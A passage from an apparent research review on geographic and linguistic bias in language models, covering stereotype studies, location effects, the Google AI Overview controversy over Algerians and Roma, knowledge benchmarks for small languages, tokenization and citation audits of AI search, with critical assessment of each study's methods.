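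Models generally produced fewer harmful associations about a group when prompted in a language whose speakers mostly belong to that group, and more about local minorities. Christians were an exception, faring worse in the seven languages of mainly Christian communities than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that in English, models often associate the word "Christian" with working-class Latin American immigrants and the stereotypes about them. Their method counts pairs of traits, so it can't separate the influence of religion from that of the immigrant stereotypes.

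These results seem to conflict with those of Di and colleagues, who found that models ranked people from China's provinces in a similar order in Chinese and English. The studies measured different things, but free writing may vary more between languages than ratings do. If so, an English-only test could miss much of what people using other languages read.

*StereoTales* provides less information about individual countries than its size might suggest. It codes origin as one of 11 world regions, so it can't distinguish Kyrgyzstan from Kazakhstan. It includes no language from sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia. About 90% of the British raters were white, so they may have missed insults that readers in India or Ukraine would recognise.

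### When the assistant knows where the user is

Models sometimes bring up a place the user never mentioned. Services often pass the user's location to the model, and Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects answers to requests unrelated to geography. They gave five models 100 such requests, repeating each one with 193 different countries as the user's location, and counted how often the answer named the country or something closely tied to it.

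One request was for a sentence with at least two "R-colored" vowels, the kind that American speakers use in "bird". With Kyrgyzstan as the location, Llama 3.1-8B wrote about residents of Bishkek, the capital, recommending rural routes to a rug market, though the need for R sounds may explain the rugs as much as the location does. When a user in Kiribati, a Pacific island state, asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B compared time to a tide there.

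Llama named the country in 8 of 19,300 answers when it was given no location, and in 6,121 (31.7%) when the location appeared both in the hidden instructions and above the user's message. When the location appeared only in the hidden instructions, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.6% for Llama.

Those instructions also told the model to "avoid being generic", which could encourage it to add local details. But four of the models still named the country in 9% to 17% of answers when a short profile without that advice appeared above the user's message. Llama's result in that test is unclear, because the paper reports 22.3% but gives a count that works out to 8.9%.

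Even when Col and Chan entered "Unknown" as the location, Llama's rate reached 2.9% in one version of the test, and models wrote about things like vacation spots for "Unknown locals". The location field seems to prompt local references even when it contains no location.

All five models mentioned the user's own country most often for users in Oceania, which consists mostly of small island states, and generally least often for users in Asia. National income did not predict the rate. The study counted place names, not stereotypes. Some users may like local references, but a person in Kiribati who asks for a metaphor about time probably doesn't want every answer to involve the sea.

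The researchers tried to remove the bias by training Llama and Qwen on neutral answers, but Llama barely changed and Qwen got worse. They conclude that such training can't eliminate the bias, though one attempt with two small models is limited evidence for that. A service could avoid most of the problem by leaving the location out when the request doesn't need it.

### The same few countries

When neither the user nor the service supplies a place, models tend to name the same few. GPT-5.1, for example, tends to name Japan or Canada, depending on the wording. In a further test by Janowicz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 answers, while GPT-5 named it in 4 and mostly named Japan. They also describe earlier research by Liu and colleagues on about 300 kinds of geographic feature. All 11 models tested there consistently named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo, and 8 mostly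 named Paris when asked for a city. GPT-3.5 seemed to give more varied answers than its successors.

Janowicz and colleagues propose measuring how strong a model's default answer is by raising the sampling temperature until other answers appear. A third country appeared in GPT-5.1's answers only at a temperature of 1.0.

An assistant that always recommends Japan could do more harm than a friend with the same habit, because it could send a great many people to the same places. It might also hardly ever mention Kyrgyzstan. Audits that name each country in turn can't detect this kind of neglect, because the researcher supplies the country. The Silicon Gaze rankings and Nguyen's 195-country stories both have this limitation.

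Models' defaults also depend on language. The *StereoTales* stories in Spanish and Portuguese were most often tied to Latin America, so a user in Lisbon who asks for a story might get one set in Brazil.

### Google's warnings about Algerians and Roma

In August 2026 the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two Google searches. The French news site Next described them in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026). When she typed in French that she was alone with an Italian, the AI summary above the results told her to enjoy the Italian charm but trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the second sentence of the summary gave the numbers for calling the police and texting the emergency services. The video went viral, and Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reported that accusations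 of racial bias had spread across the French media.

English-speaking users had already noticed similar answers. Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported them on 20 August in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced the harmful answer when the query named a Muslim, but not when it named a Christian or a Hindu. Other users saw it for other groups. Mitra, who researches information retrieval, thinks that results almost certainly vary with the user, place and time, and that Google may also pick answers partly at random.

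Saliou repeated the French experiment with Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three seemed to favour the Western nationalities tested and to disfavour several African ones. All three also presented "gitans", a French word for Roma, as dangerous from the start. Saliou attributes this to the prevalence of anti-Roma racism. That is plausible, but questioning the assistants can't show where the portrayal came from. Imperatrice (2026) also repeated the experiment with several models and origins for the technology site Numerama, in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*.

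The contrast is hard to dismiss because only one word changed. "I am alone with" could be a call for help, but no more so with an Algerian than with an Italian. The episode doesn't show how often users got such answers, since people share the shocking ones and ignore the rest. It also doesn't show whether Google's summaries took the warning from web pages or from the model's own associations. The repeat tests on other assistants make it less likely that the fault is peculiar to Google.

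LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) linked the affair to *StereoTales*. The comparison is only partly apt. *StereoTales* could not have found this stereotype because none of its 19 attributes records whether a character is dangerous.

Google's response is poorly documented. Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026) reports that Google admitted on 20 August that such results were "not what they should be" and promised corrections, but an AI wrote this summary and no person checked it before publication. Saliou dates the comedian's discovery to 23 August, so Google's statement may have been about the English answers. A few days later, according to Le Fil IA, the same searches produced neutral replies that asked for more context. Fraga's *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem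 muçulmanos e nacionalidades* (2026) also reported a correction.

Google had reacted differently in July, when users found that its summaries changed depending on whether someone wanted only a white doctor or only a black one. It blamed the websites it had drawn on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Neutral replies to the August searches don't show whether Google changed anything beyond its answers to the phrases that had caused the scandal. Testing that would take searches on many nationalities, with several wordings and enough repeats to measure how often the warnings still appear.

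## Tests of what models know about small places and in small languages

A model may get a question about a small country wrong because it learned little about the place or because it handles the language of the question badly. Antigua and Barbuda has only the first problem. Its people speak English, but there are only about 100,000 of them, and much of what outsiders write about the country is for tourists. Greenland has the second problem. Scientists, journalists and governments write a great deal about it in English and Danish, but Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers and little text online. Training a model on more Greenlandic would help Greenlanders but not Antiguans. A question in Kyrgyz about Kyrgyz food may run into both problems, and a single accuracy score can't show which one caused a wrong answer.

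### Early tests by country

In an early test, *WorldBench* (2024), Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi asked models for the same World Bank statistics about different countries. Stillman and Kruspe write in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs* that *WorldBench* found significant biases affecting lower-income countries. The models *WorldBench* tested are now outdated.

Stillman and Kruspe gave four open models 20 random coordinates in each of 177 countries and asked which country each point was in. The best model, Llama 3-8B, identified an average of 13.3 of the 20 points correctly for European countries and 3.3 for African countries. A version of Llama 3 almost nine times as large did worse. Hardly anybody asks an assistant such a question, though, and a model could fail this test and still answer other questions about a country well.

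Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, tested ten older models with four indicators. For the simplest one, they gave a model the name of a capital, or of a city with more than 100,000 people, and had it name the country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models:

| Model | African capitals | European capitals | Oceanian capitals | African cities | European cities | Oceanian cities |
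|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55.6 | 74.0 | 16.7 | 19.2 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 93.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.7 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 80.6 | 70.9 | 93.3 |

The paper concludes that models perform worst on Africa. That is true of BERT, an early and very small model, but GPT-3.5 did better on Africa than on Europe. The results for Oceania depend on whether the test uses capitals or large cities. The region's 24 capitals include those of many small island states, while most of its 30 large cities are in Australia and New Zealand. A test of large cities therefore leaves out nearly all the Pacific islands, where most of the models' gaps in knowledge about the region were.

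Two other indicators compare real distances with distances inside the model. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the more the lists for two cities differ, the greater the "semantic distance" between them. The researchers looked for places that a model holds unusually far from the rest of the world, using this index:

distortion = (1 + semantic distance) ÷ (1 + geographic distance)

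Europe scored highest and Oceania lowest for every model in the comparison. The paper presents this order as a distortion, but geography alone could produce it. For example, a model might put all cities at the same semantic distance from each other, say 0.4. A central city whose average geographic distance from the others is 0.35 (on a scale from 0 to 1) would then score 1.4 ÷ 1.35 = 1.04, while a remote city with an average of 0.7 would score 1.4 ÷ 1.7 = 0.82. The index is therefore weak evidence about how well models represent any region.

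In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama-3 8B 1,704 questions, covering eight statistics about AI, such as private investment and patents, for each of 213 countries and territories. Of the answers, 11.4% gave a number and 44.0% stated that the model had no data. Most of the rest were general remarks. Ten of the 30 places with the most refusals were in sub-Saharan Africa, and Hung concludes that the model has less information about the Global South.

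The audit can't support that conclusion. Hung didn't check whether any of the numbers were right, and the questions were about figures from 2025, after Meta had released the model, so a refusal was usually the best answer. The 20 places for which the model most often gave a number include Kyrgyzstan, Madagascar and Anguilla but not the United States or China, which looks more like guessing than knowledge. Angola is on both lists, which suggests that eight questions are too few to establish much about a country. Hung did the work in a two-day hackathon and presents it as a pilot for a larger audit. Even a careful audit of this model would be weak evidence about current assistants, because the model is small and dates from 2024.

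Models can also do badly on small places in rich countries. Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, tested models on over 12,000 question-answer pairs drawn from census data, local news and social media. The models did better for cities than for rural areas on questions from news, but better for rural areas on questions from social media, apparently because conversations in big cities are full of slang and hard to follow. The places a model seems to know best can therefore depend on where the questions come from. The models also handled concrete, physical questions better than questions about how people in a community relate to each other.

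In *LocalBench* (2025), a related test of knowledge about US counties, models got at most 56.8% of narrative questions right and under 15.5% of numerical ones. Web search helped Gemini but made GPT models less accurate.

### Missing facts or weak language?

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, designed a test to tell the two gaps apart. Native speakers of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics such as the fertility rate, and translated them into English. The researchers put these questions to eight models in all five languages, and asked them about the UK and the US as well as Nigeria. A model that knows a fact but struggles with Yoruba should get it right in English, while a model that never learned the fact should fail in every language. On average, the models got these percentages right:

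| Country in the question | Asked in English | Asked in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2 | 26.6 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 27.5 |
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Missing facts lowered scores more than language did. In English, the models scored 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the US. Switching from English to Yoruba, the hardest of the five languages, lowered scores on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points. For the strongest models, language made little difference. GPT-5.6 got 28% of the Nigerian questions right in English and averaged 27% across the four Nigerian languages, while Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% to 6%.

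The researchers also let the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language, which barely changed the scores. They conclude that a model that fails in Yoruba doesn't know the fact. The test doesn't show this, because the model still had to understand a question in Yoruba, and models gave nearly twice as many correct answers when the same questions were in English.

Most of the Nigerian questions also concern a narrow kind of fact, since the answers to 81 of the 100 come from a single 2025 report on a 2024 health survey. Some of the models may have been trained before the report came out. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation for the models' errors because the models did no better on the 2006 census, but only three questions are about that census. They suggest the cause is instead that the figures appear in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly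 prose. American figures start out in tables too, but journalists and websites presumably repeat them in sentences much more often.

The gap is very different for better-known facts. The team asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about each of Africa's 54 countries, and it got 98% right on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on statistics. The questions on politics and culture were mostly about prominent facts, such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. An assistant will almost certainly name the capital of Chad correctly, but it may get the country's child mortality rate wrong unless it searches the web and finds the official figure.

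*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) adds to the evidence that models do not always score lower on questions about Africa. One open model, Velvet-14B, correctly answered 66% of 341 questions about Africa and 59% of 4,288 about Europe, though the European questions may have been harder.

### Asking in the local language

For everyday culture, the language of the question may matter more. Afolabi and colleagues contrast their results with *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test in 15 African languages, which concluded that weak language understanding was the main problem. They suggest that models know everyday culture fairly well, so there are more questions they could answer if they understood the language better.

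*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, with over 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams, in 91 languages and from 86 countries. It separates regional facts that English reference works cover, such as major wars, from local knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs and cooking techniques. In the original languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model overall, correctly answered 86% of the questions about regional facts and 75% of those about local knowledge. Its score on local knowledge fell to 63% when the questions were in English.

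On questions about particular regions, all four commercial models scored 4 to 10 percentage points higher in the original language than in English. Of the 20 open models, 18 did better in English. The difference is probably because the commercial models handle the languages better, but translation could also contribute, since an English version can lose the word that identifies a local custom.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to subtract the effect of a model's general command of a language. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages other than English, with questions about local culture and questions that need no local knowledge. They estimated each model's ability on a scale that takes the difficulty of the questions into account, and then calculated:

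local knowledge advantage = (ability in local language − ability in English, on cultural questions) − (ability in local language − ability in English, on general questions)

For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources in the study, the advantage averaged −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95 in log-odds. A model that got half of each kind of question right in English would drop to about 23% on the general questions in Telugu or Nepali, but only to 43% on the cultural ones. The advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Native speakers had removed poor translations, so translation errors are less of a worry here than in *INCLUDE-2.0*.

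The Nigerian results seem to contradict this, since Yoruba questions about Nigeria got the lowest score of all. But switching to Yoruba lowered the models' scores by 9 points on Nigeria and 24 on the US, which would count as a local advantage of about 0.3 on the scale that Zhang and colleagues use. Afolabi and colleagues argue instead that the models had so little knowledge of Nigeria that their score could not fall much further. The proportions fit this explanation better, because switching to Yoruba removed 44% of the correct answers about Nigeria and 47% of those about the US.

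For the strongest models, the language gap has become small in many of the languages that have good tests, and English is sometimes the worse choice for a local question. Knowledge of obscure local facts has improved too, but it still lags behind knowledge of widely documented ones. From Gemma 3-27B to Gemma 4-31B, both open models from Google, accuracy in the original languages rose from 47% to 57% on knowledge found mainly in local sources and from 69% to 80% on widely documented regional facts, so the difference stayed about the same. People who use small or cheap models are more likely to face both the language gap and the missing facts.

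### How splitting words penalises some languages

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be words or parts of words. Developers build the list of possible tokens from pieces that occur often in a sample of text. Common English words usually get their own token, but the tokenizer tends to split words from low-resource languages into fragments.

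One question in *NaijaFacts* asks what the abbreviation NPC stands for, and it is ten words long in both English and Hausa. As an illustration, suppose a tokenizer has a token for every English word in the question but only for "NPC", "a" and "na" in the Hausa version. It cuts the other Hausa words into pieces of up to three characters:

| Language | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | What · does · NPC · stand · for · in · Nigeria · 's · population · statistics · system · ? | 12 |
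| Hausa | Men · ene · ma' · ana · r · NPC · a · tsa · rin · kid · idd · iga · r · yaw · an · jam · a'a · na · Naj · eri · ya · ? | 22 |

Real tokenizers split words less regularly, and the ratio varies between tokenizers. Companies usually charge developers by the token, so the Hausa question in this example would cost nearly twice as much to process as the English one. It would also take up nearly twice as much of the text a model can handle at once. Fragments such as "idd" mean little by themselves, and the model has few Hausa examples to learn from about how they combine.

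Decoupes and colleagues found that, for models that write text, the token list is not a reliable clue to what the model knows about a place. The list was one of their four indicators, and they point out that BERT's list includes London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The list used for GPT-3.5 included only about 1% of large African cities, yet the model matched 81% of those cities to the right country. The few city names on such lists tend to be there because they look like ordinary words, as Bath does.

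### Machine-translated Wikipedias

For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the few large collections of text that developers can easily obtain. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. A model trained on such pages may learn translation errors as normal usage, and people may then use that model to write more pages.

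Although Greenlandic is an official language, only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its Wikipedia edition over two decades, and most of the articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the text came from experimental translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense. The only active administrator, who has academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete the nonsense. A recommendation to close the edition cited the risk of harm to the language, the lack of real users and an apparently negative attitude towards the project in Greenland.

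The Greenlandic case is good evidence that bad text can fill a small Wikipedia, but it doesn't show how much the text harms a model. A developer might filter out the pages or have better Greenlandic sources. Researchers could measure the effect by training a small model with and without the pages and having Greenlandic speakers judge the results.

These pages also make article counts an unreliable measure of how much real text a language has. Afolabi and colleagues used such counts to compare the languages in their test. Nigerian Pidgin had the fewest articles, about 1,600, but the models scored less than 3 points lower in it than in English, probably because so much of its vocabulary comes from English.

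### Why good tests are scarce

The easiest way to test a model in a small language is to translate an English test. But the best-known English tests contain many questions about the United States, so a Yoruba translation, for example, may measure whether a model can discuss American institutions in Yoruba. Questions by local authors avoid this problem, but they take longer to write, and someone who knows the language still has to check the answers.

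Researchers often give part of that work to a language model. Afolabi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 mark all the answers, including its own, and left human marking to future work. This is a modest risk for numerical answers but a bigger one for sentences in Igbo. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5.5, one of the models they were testing, to translate the questions into English and sort them by type. People checked a sample of the sorting, but not all the translations.

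That affects the study's findings about missing knowledge. The researchers call a question "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models did no better than chance on it in both English and the original language. Among questions about regional facts and local knowledge, 34% were dark for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria, compared with 13.6% overall. The figure for Paraguay, where most of the questions were in the Indigenous language Guaraní, was 17%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models lack the knowledge. But if GPT-5.5 mistranslated a question in Ewe, a language of Ghana, the models could know the fact and still fail both versions. On about half of the dark questions for Ghana and Nigeria, the models did significantly worse than chance. Ignorance alone would normally produce scores near chance, so these results suggest a shared misconception, a bad translation or a wrong answer key.

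Small samples make some scores hard to interpret. The Galician part of the test, from north-western Spain, has 350 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The best model got 31.7% right, and random guessing would get 25%. Galician is very close to Portuguese, which models handle well, so unusually hard or faulty questions seem a more likely explanation for the low score than poor ability in Galician. In Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, the small Gemma 3-4B scored 27% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 23%. Both scores are close to guessing, so the difference is no reason to prefer Gemma for Oromo. Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages or countries, because the exams differ in subject and difficulty.

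Some researchers generate questions automatically instead. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) computes questions and answers from geographic databases and selects places by income and population density, so that it also covers poor and sparsely populated ones. This reduces the need for human authors but limits the questions to what the databases record, which is unlikely to include much about local food or customs. People who know the place and can write in its language still have to write those questions. Even *INCLUDE-2.0* has no questions in Kyrgyz, Greenlandic or any language of the Pacific islands.

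## Records of which sources assistants cite

When an assistant searches the web, it usually shows links to some of the pages it used. Researchers can measure how much the assistant relies on foreign sources by counting how many of the links come from the country the question is about.

In a citation audit, researchers ask each question several times, changing only the language or the user's apparent location. They save the links, assign each website to a country and calculate what share is local. Ideally they also type the same questions into an ordinary search engine, because a low local share may only mean that local websites have little on the subject.

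The links an assistant cites don't show what its model learned in pretraining. To study that, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) at McGill University tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off.

### News about Latin America

Francisco Kerche, who led the Silicon Gaze audit, also led the citation audit that follows these steps most fully. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with Google, Bing and Yahoo in November 2026.

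The team took 1,901 events in nine countries from GDELT, a database of news coverage from around the world. The events dated from April and May 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o mini turned each headline into a question and translated it into Spanish, Portuguese or, for Haiti, French. The team then asked each question as four kinds of user: a "local" in the country using its language, a "tourist" there using English, a "diaspora" user in the United States using the local language, and a "foreigner" in the United States using English. The models answered through the API with web search available, and the team kept the first ten results from each search engine.

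To find a news site's country, they looked first at the ending of its address, such as .br for Brazil. Endings like .com don't identify a country, so for those sites they used the country of registration or, failing that, the country that sent the most visitors. They also classified the 500 most common news sites by hand, which covered 84% of the news sources.

For local users, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets in the search engines' results were domestic. All four models returned a smaller share. The table gives the difference from the average search engine in percentage points:

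| Model | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5 | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

Local users were the only group that got less domestic news from every model than from the search engines. For the other three groups, the result depended on the model. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave English-speaking users more domestic news than the search engines did.

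The study also measured how varied the news was. Suppose you pick two answers at random and then one news outlet from each. If C is the chance that you pick the same outlet twice, then:

effective number of outlets = 1 ÷ C

A system that drew evenly on 40 outlets would have a C of 1/40 and a score of 40. The score would be much lower for a system that cited many outlets but cited a few of them far more often than the rest.

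For foreigners asking about events in a single country, the search engines scored between 80 and 87 and the models between 12 and 45. For local users, the two groups overlapped: Bing 54, Yahoo 45, Grok 42, Claude 29, Google 24, Perplexity 18 and GPT-4o mini 16. Two of the four models therefore drew on a wider range of outlets than Google, the most widely used search engine. According to the paper's subtitle, language models use less diverse news than search engines, but the evidence is much stronger in English than in the local languages.

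Some of the events have little to do with the country they are filed under. One of the paper's sample questions, filed under Mexico, is about a weekend of Cinco de Mayo and Kentucky Derby events in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest. Systems have little reason to cite a domestic newspaper for such questions, so the questions lower every system's domestic share. This affects the 41.3% figure more than the comparison between models and search engines. The age of the models is a bigger problem. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were small, cheap models even in 2025, and the study can't show whether current assistants have the same deficit.

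### Six BBC news services

A foreign source matters more if it makes the answer wrong. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded both the links and the accuracy of the answers. They had Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions from articles on six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, and the French-language service for Africa. On each of 14 days in February 2026, it wrote 25 questions per service from that day's articles, for a total of 2,100. The researchers put each question, in the language of its article, to six models with web search on.

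The models averaged 79% in Hindi, the worst language for every model, and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. Users would probably see lower accuracy, since it fell by about 16 points in a one-day test without answer options.

English Wikipedia was the most-cited website overall. It was also the most-cited for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of the links, followed by the English-language *Hindustan Times* with 2.5% and the Hindi outlet Aaj Tak with 2.2%. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together had 5.4% of the links, while RBC, the most-cited Russian-language outlet, had 2.2%.

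When asked one question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, the models answered from English-language shipping pages, which put it at 10–12%. A BBC Hindi article put it at 7%. Both figures could be correct, because the sources may have counted different groups or years, but a Hindi reader who had seen the article would think the assistant was wrong.

Suzgun and colleagues suggest that this switch to English pages partly explains the Hindi gap. That is plausible, but the citation counts are weak evidence for it. English Wikipedia was also among the three most-cited sites for questions in Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where accuracy was almost as high as in English. A site can also be the most cited with 3.1% of the links even if Hindi outlets together have far more.

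Two other things probably contributed. BBC Hindi published more about local affairs, transport and education, which the models handled worse in every language, although Hindi still lagged when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. The researchers also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the results, so a user in Delhi might get better answers.

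There is stronger evidence that searching was the weak point. Three language models classified the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39%, the assistant had found nothing relevant, and in 33% it had found a page on the right topic with different details. It had misread the right page in only 3%.

### Publishers who block AI companies

A source may also be missing because its publisher doesn't want AI companies to use it. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude almost never did. The BBC asks AI companies' crawlers not to collect its web pages, and Suzgun and colleagues suspect that some companies follow this request more strictly than others.

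Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages. The Swedish answers relied heavily on English-language pages, even though the researchers used a Swedish internet address. The answers cited none of Sweden's major commercial news outlets, although those outlets had covered the election. The researchers attribute this to the outlets' decision to block AI crawlers. If they are right, a better search system would not have led Copilot to cite them, but a licensing deal might have.

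Across the five languages, almost 40% of Copilot's citations of professional news media named the wrong source, contained a factual error, or both. Counting where links come from can't detect these errors.

### Local to the story or local to the user

The Swedish study measured whether users see the press of their own country, even though a Swedish newspaper is no more local to Taiwan than the BBC is. The Latin American study measured whether users see the press of the country they ask about, so an assistant could do well in one study and badly in the other.

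Timothy Koskie's study of Copilot in Australia is similar to the Swedish one. According to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026), Koskie collected 434 news summaries as an Australian user, using seven prompts that Copilot had suggested. Only about a fifth of the summaries linked to any Australian outlet, and three of the seven prompts never produced an Australian link. But the prompts had a global focus, and one asked for the day's top global news stories, so many foreign links are unsurprising. The result shows little about how Copilot would answer a question about Australia.

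Researchers can also look at the places an answer mentions instead of its links. In *Using LLMs for News*, BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues asked three assistants for the day's news while appearing to be in 18 countries. They averaged the distance from the user to every place in the answer and scaled it from 0 (entirely local) to 1. Answers scored 0.25 for France and 0.63 for Argentina. They interpret such differences as a bias towards the Global North, but Argentina is far from most other countries, so the same summary of world news would score higher in Buenos Aires than in Paris.

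### Health questions and what counts as local

Two studies from September 2026 looked at health, where a local source can matter for practical reasons, such as which medicines are available. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, sent 120 popular health queries to Google from 11 countries and recorded the links in its AI summaries (AI Overviews). For queries in English, 48% of the links for Australia and 41% for the United Kingdom were local, compared with 8.5% for Norway, 2.3% for India and 0.2% for Nigeria.

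Asking in another of the country's languages raised the local share from 16.6% to 57.5% in Japan, from 11.5% to 40.2% in Singapore, from 4.6% to 42.1% in Malaysia and from 2.7% to 36.4% in South Korea. Zha and Chang call this the native language, but they had translations only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the Malaysian figure presumably comes from Chinese queries. Queries in Malay, the country's official language, might give a different result.

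The study treats a site as Indian only if its address ends in .in. The *Hindustan Times* would count as foreign under that rule because its address ends in .com. So would videos from MedSurge India, one of the YouTube channels the summaries cited most often, because they are on youtube.com. The researchers used a broader rule for American sites, counting .gov and .edu addresses as local, along with a few large health institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. The figures for India and Nigeria are therefore probably too low, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap with Australia.

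The other study shows how much the definition can matter. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews on mental health. (This is not the Nguyen who studied nationalities in stories.) They asked 20 questions in English and repeated three of them in six other languages, including Twi, which millions of people speak in Ghana. The three repeated questions were about how doctors diagnose depression, what help exists for suicidal thoughts, and which sources of information are trustworthy.

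On those three questions, ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources per answer in English and 4.3 in Twi. A third of its Twi answers cited none, so the rest averaged about six. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language, which suggests that the drop comes more from how ChatGPT works than from a shortage of pages to cite. A few very long lists may also have raised ChatGPT's English average. Across all 20 English questions, it averaged 32 sources per answer, but a typical answer had 10 to 12.

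The researchers then measured in two ways whether the links suited the language. Imagine 1,000 links from the answers in Twi:

1. They first counted links to national domains, which for Twi means addresses ending in .gh, for Ghana. There would be 25 of these, or 2.5%.
2. They then added pages on other domains whose address contained a sign of the language, such as a language code. That would add 351 links and bring the total to 376, or 37.6%.
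3. The remaining 624 links would show no sign of either Ghana or Twi.

The table gives both percentages for all six languages:

| Language | National domains only | With native-language pages elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Twi | 2.5 | 37.6 |
| Nepali | 3.9 | 24.9 |
| Spanish | 11.3 | 46.2 |
| Hindi | 11.8 | 35.9 |
| Ukrainian | 31.1 | 42.6 |
| Japanese | 77.3 | 78.4 |

Neither figure for Twi measures the share of sources that are Ghanaian. A Ghanaian clinic that publishes in English on a .com address would fail both tests, while an American charity's leaflet in Twi would pass the second. Which figure is more useful depends on the question. The leaflet may be enough for a reader who wants to know the symptoms of depression, but someone in Accra with suicidal thoughts needs a phone number that works in Ghana, which the leaflet may not have. The problem is larger for Spanish, because many of the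 added pages were translations on US government sites.

The percentages also come from only 90 Twi answers, all collected by people in the United States. A user in Ghana might get more local links.

As a check, Nguyen and colleagues sent the same prompts through the companies' APIs. GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only half of them and cited 31 websites in total, while ChatGPT had cited 641 in English alone. In Spanish, the share of links to national domains was 11.3% in the products and 28.4% through the APIs. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but the gap still makes the API-only results for Latin America less certain.

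### Questions about African crises

The African Humanitarian AI Citation Index records the sources that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity cite on conflict, hunger, displacement and similar subjects in ten African countries. Its author describes it in *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible*, an article in African Arguments. Of 1,083 citations, 5.5% went to organisations based in the country concerned and 68.8% to UN agencies or other multilateral bodies. Some assistants did not show all their sources, but the ChatGPT record was complete and had a similar pattern, with 7.2% of citations going to local organisations.

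Kenya accounted for 31 of the 60 local citations. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had none out of 100, and Sudan also had none. All the questions were in English, which Kenyan organisations commonly publish in, while Congolese ones are more likely to use French. Given the health results, French questions about Congo would probably find at least a few local sources. The author also points out that many humanitarian organisations have their regional offices in Nairobi, which may explain some of Kenya's lead.

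The index can't show how many good local sources existed for each question. UN agencies publish a great deal about these crises, and a UN page may be the best available source for the number of displaced people in Sudan. It is less obviously the best source on whether aid is reaching people, since UN agencies run much of the aid themselves.

### Hungary, Romania and Spain

The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* records assistants' answers to questions about national news and public affairs, one country at a time. For Hungary, the center put 20 questions to the free versions of ten assistants in English and Hungarian. It rephrased each question about 8,000 times and archived some 320,000 answers, but the published figures come from a coded sample of 400, or 40 per assistant.

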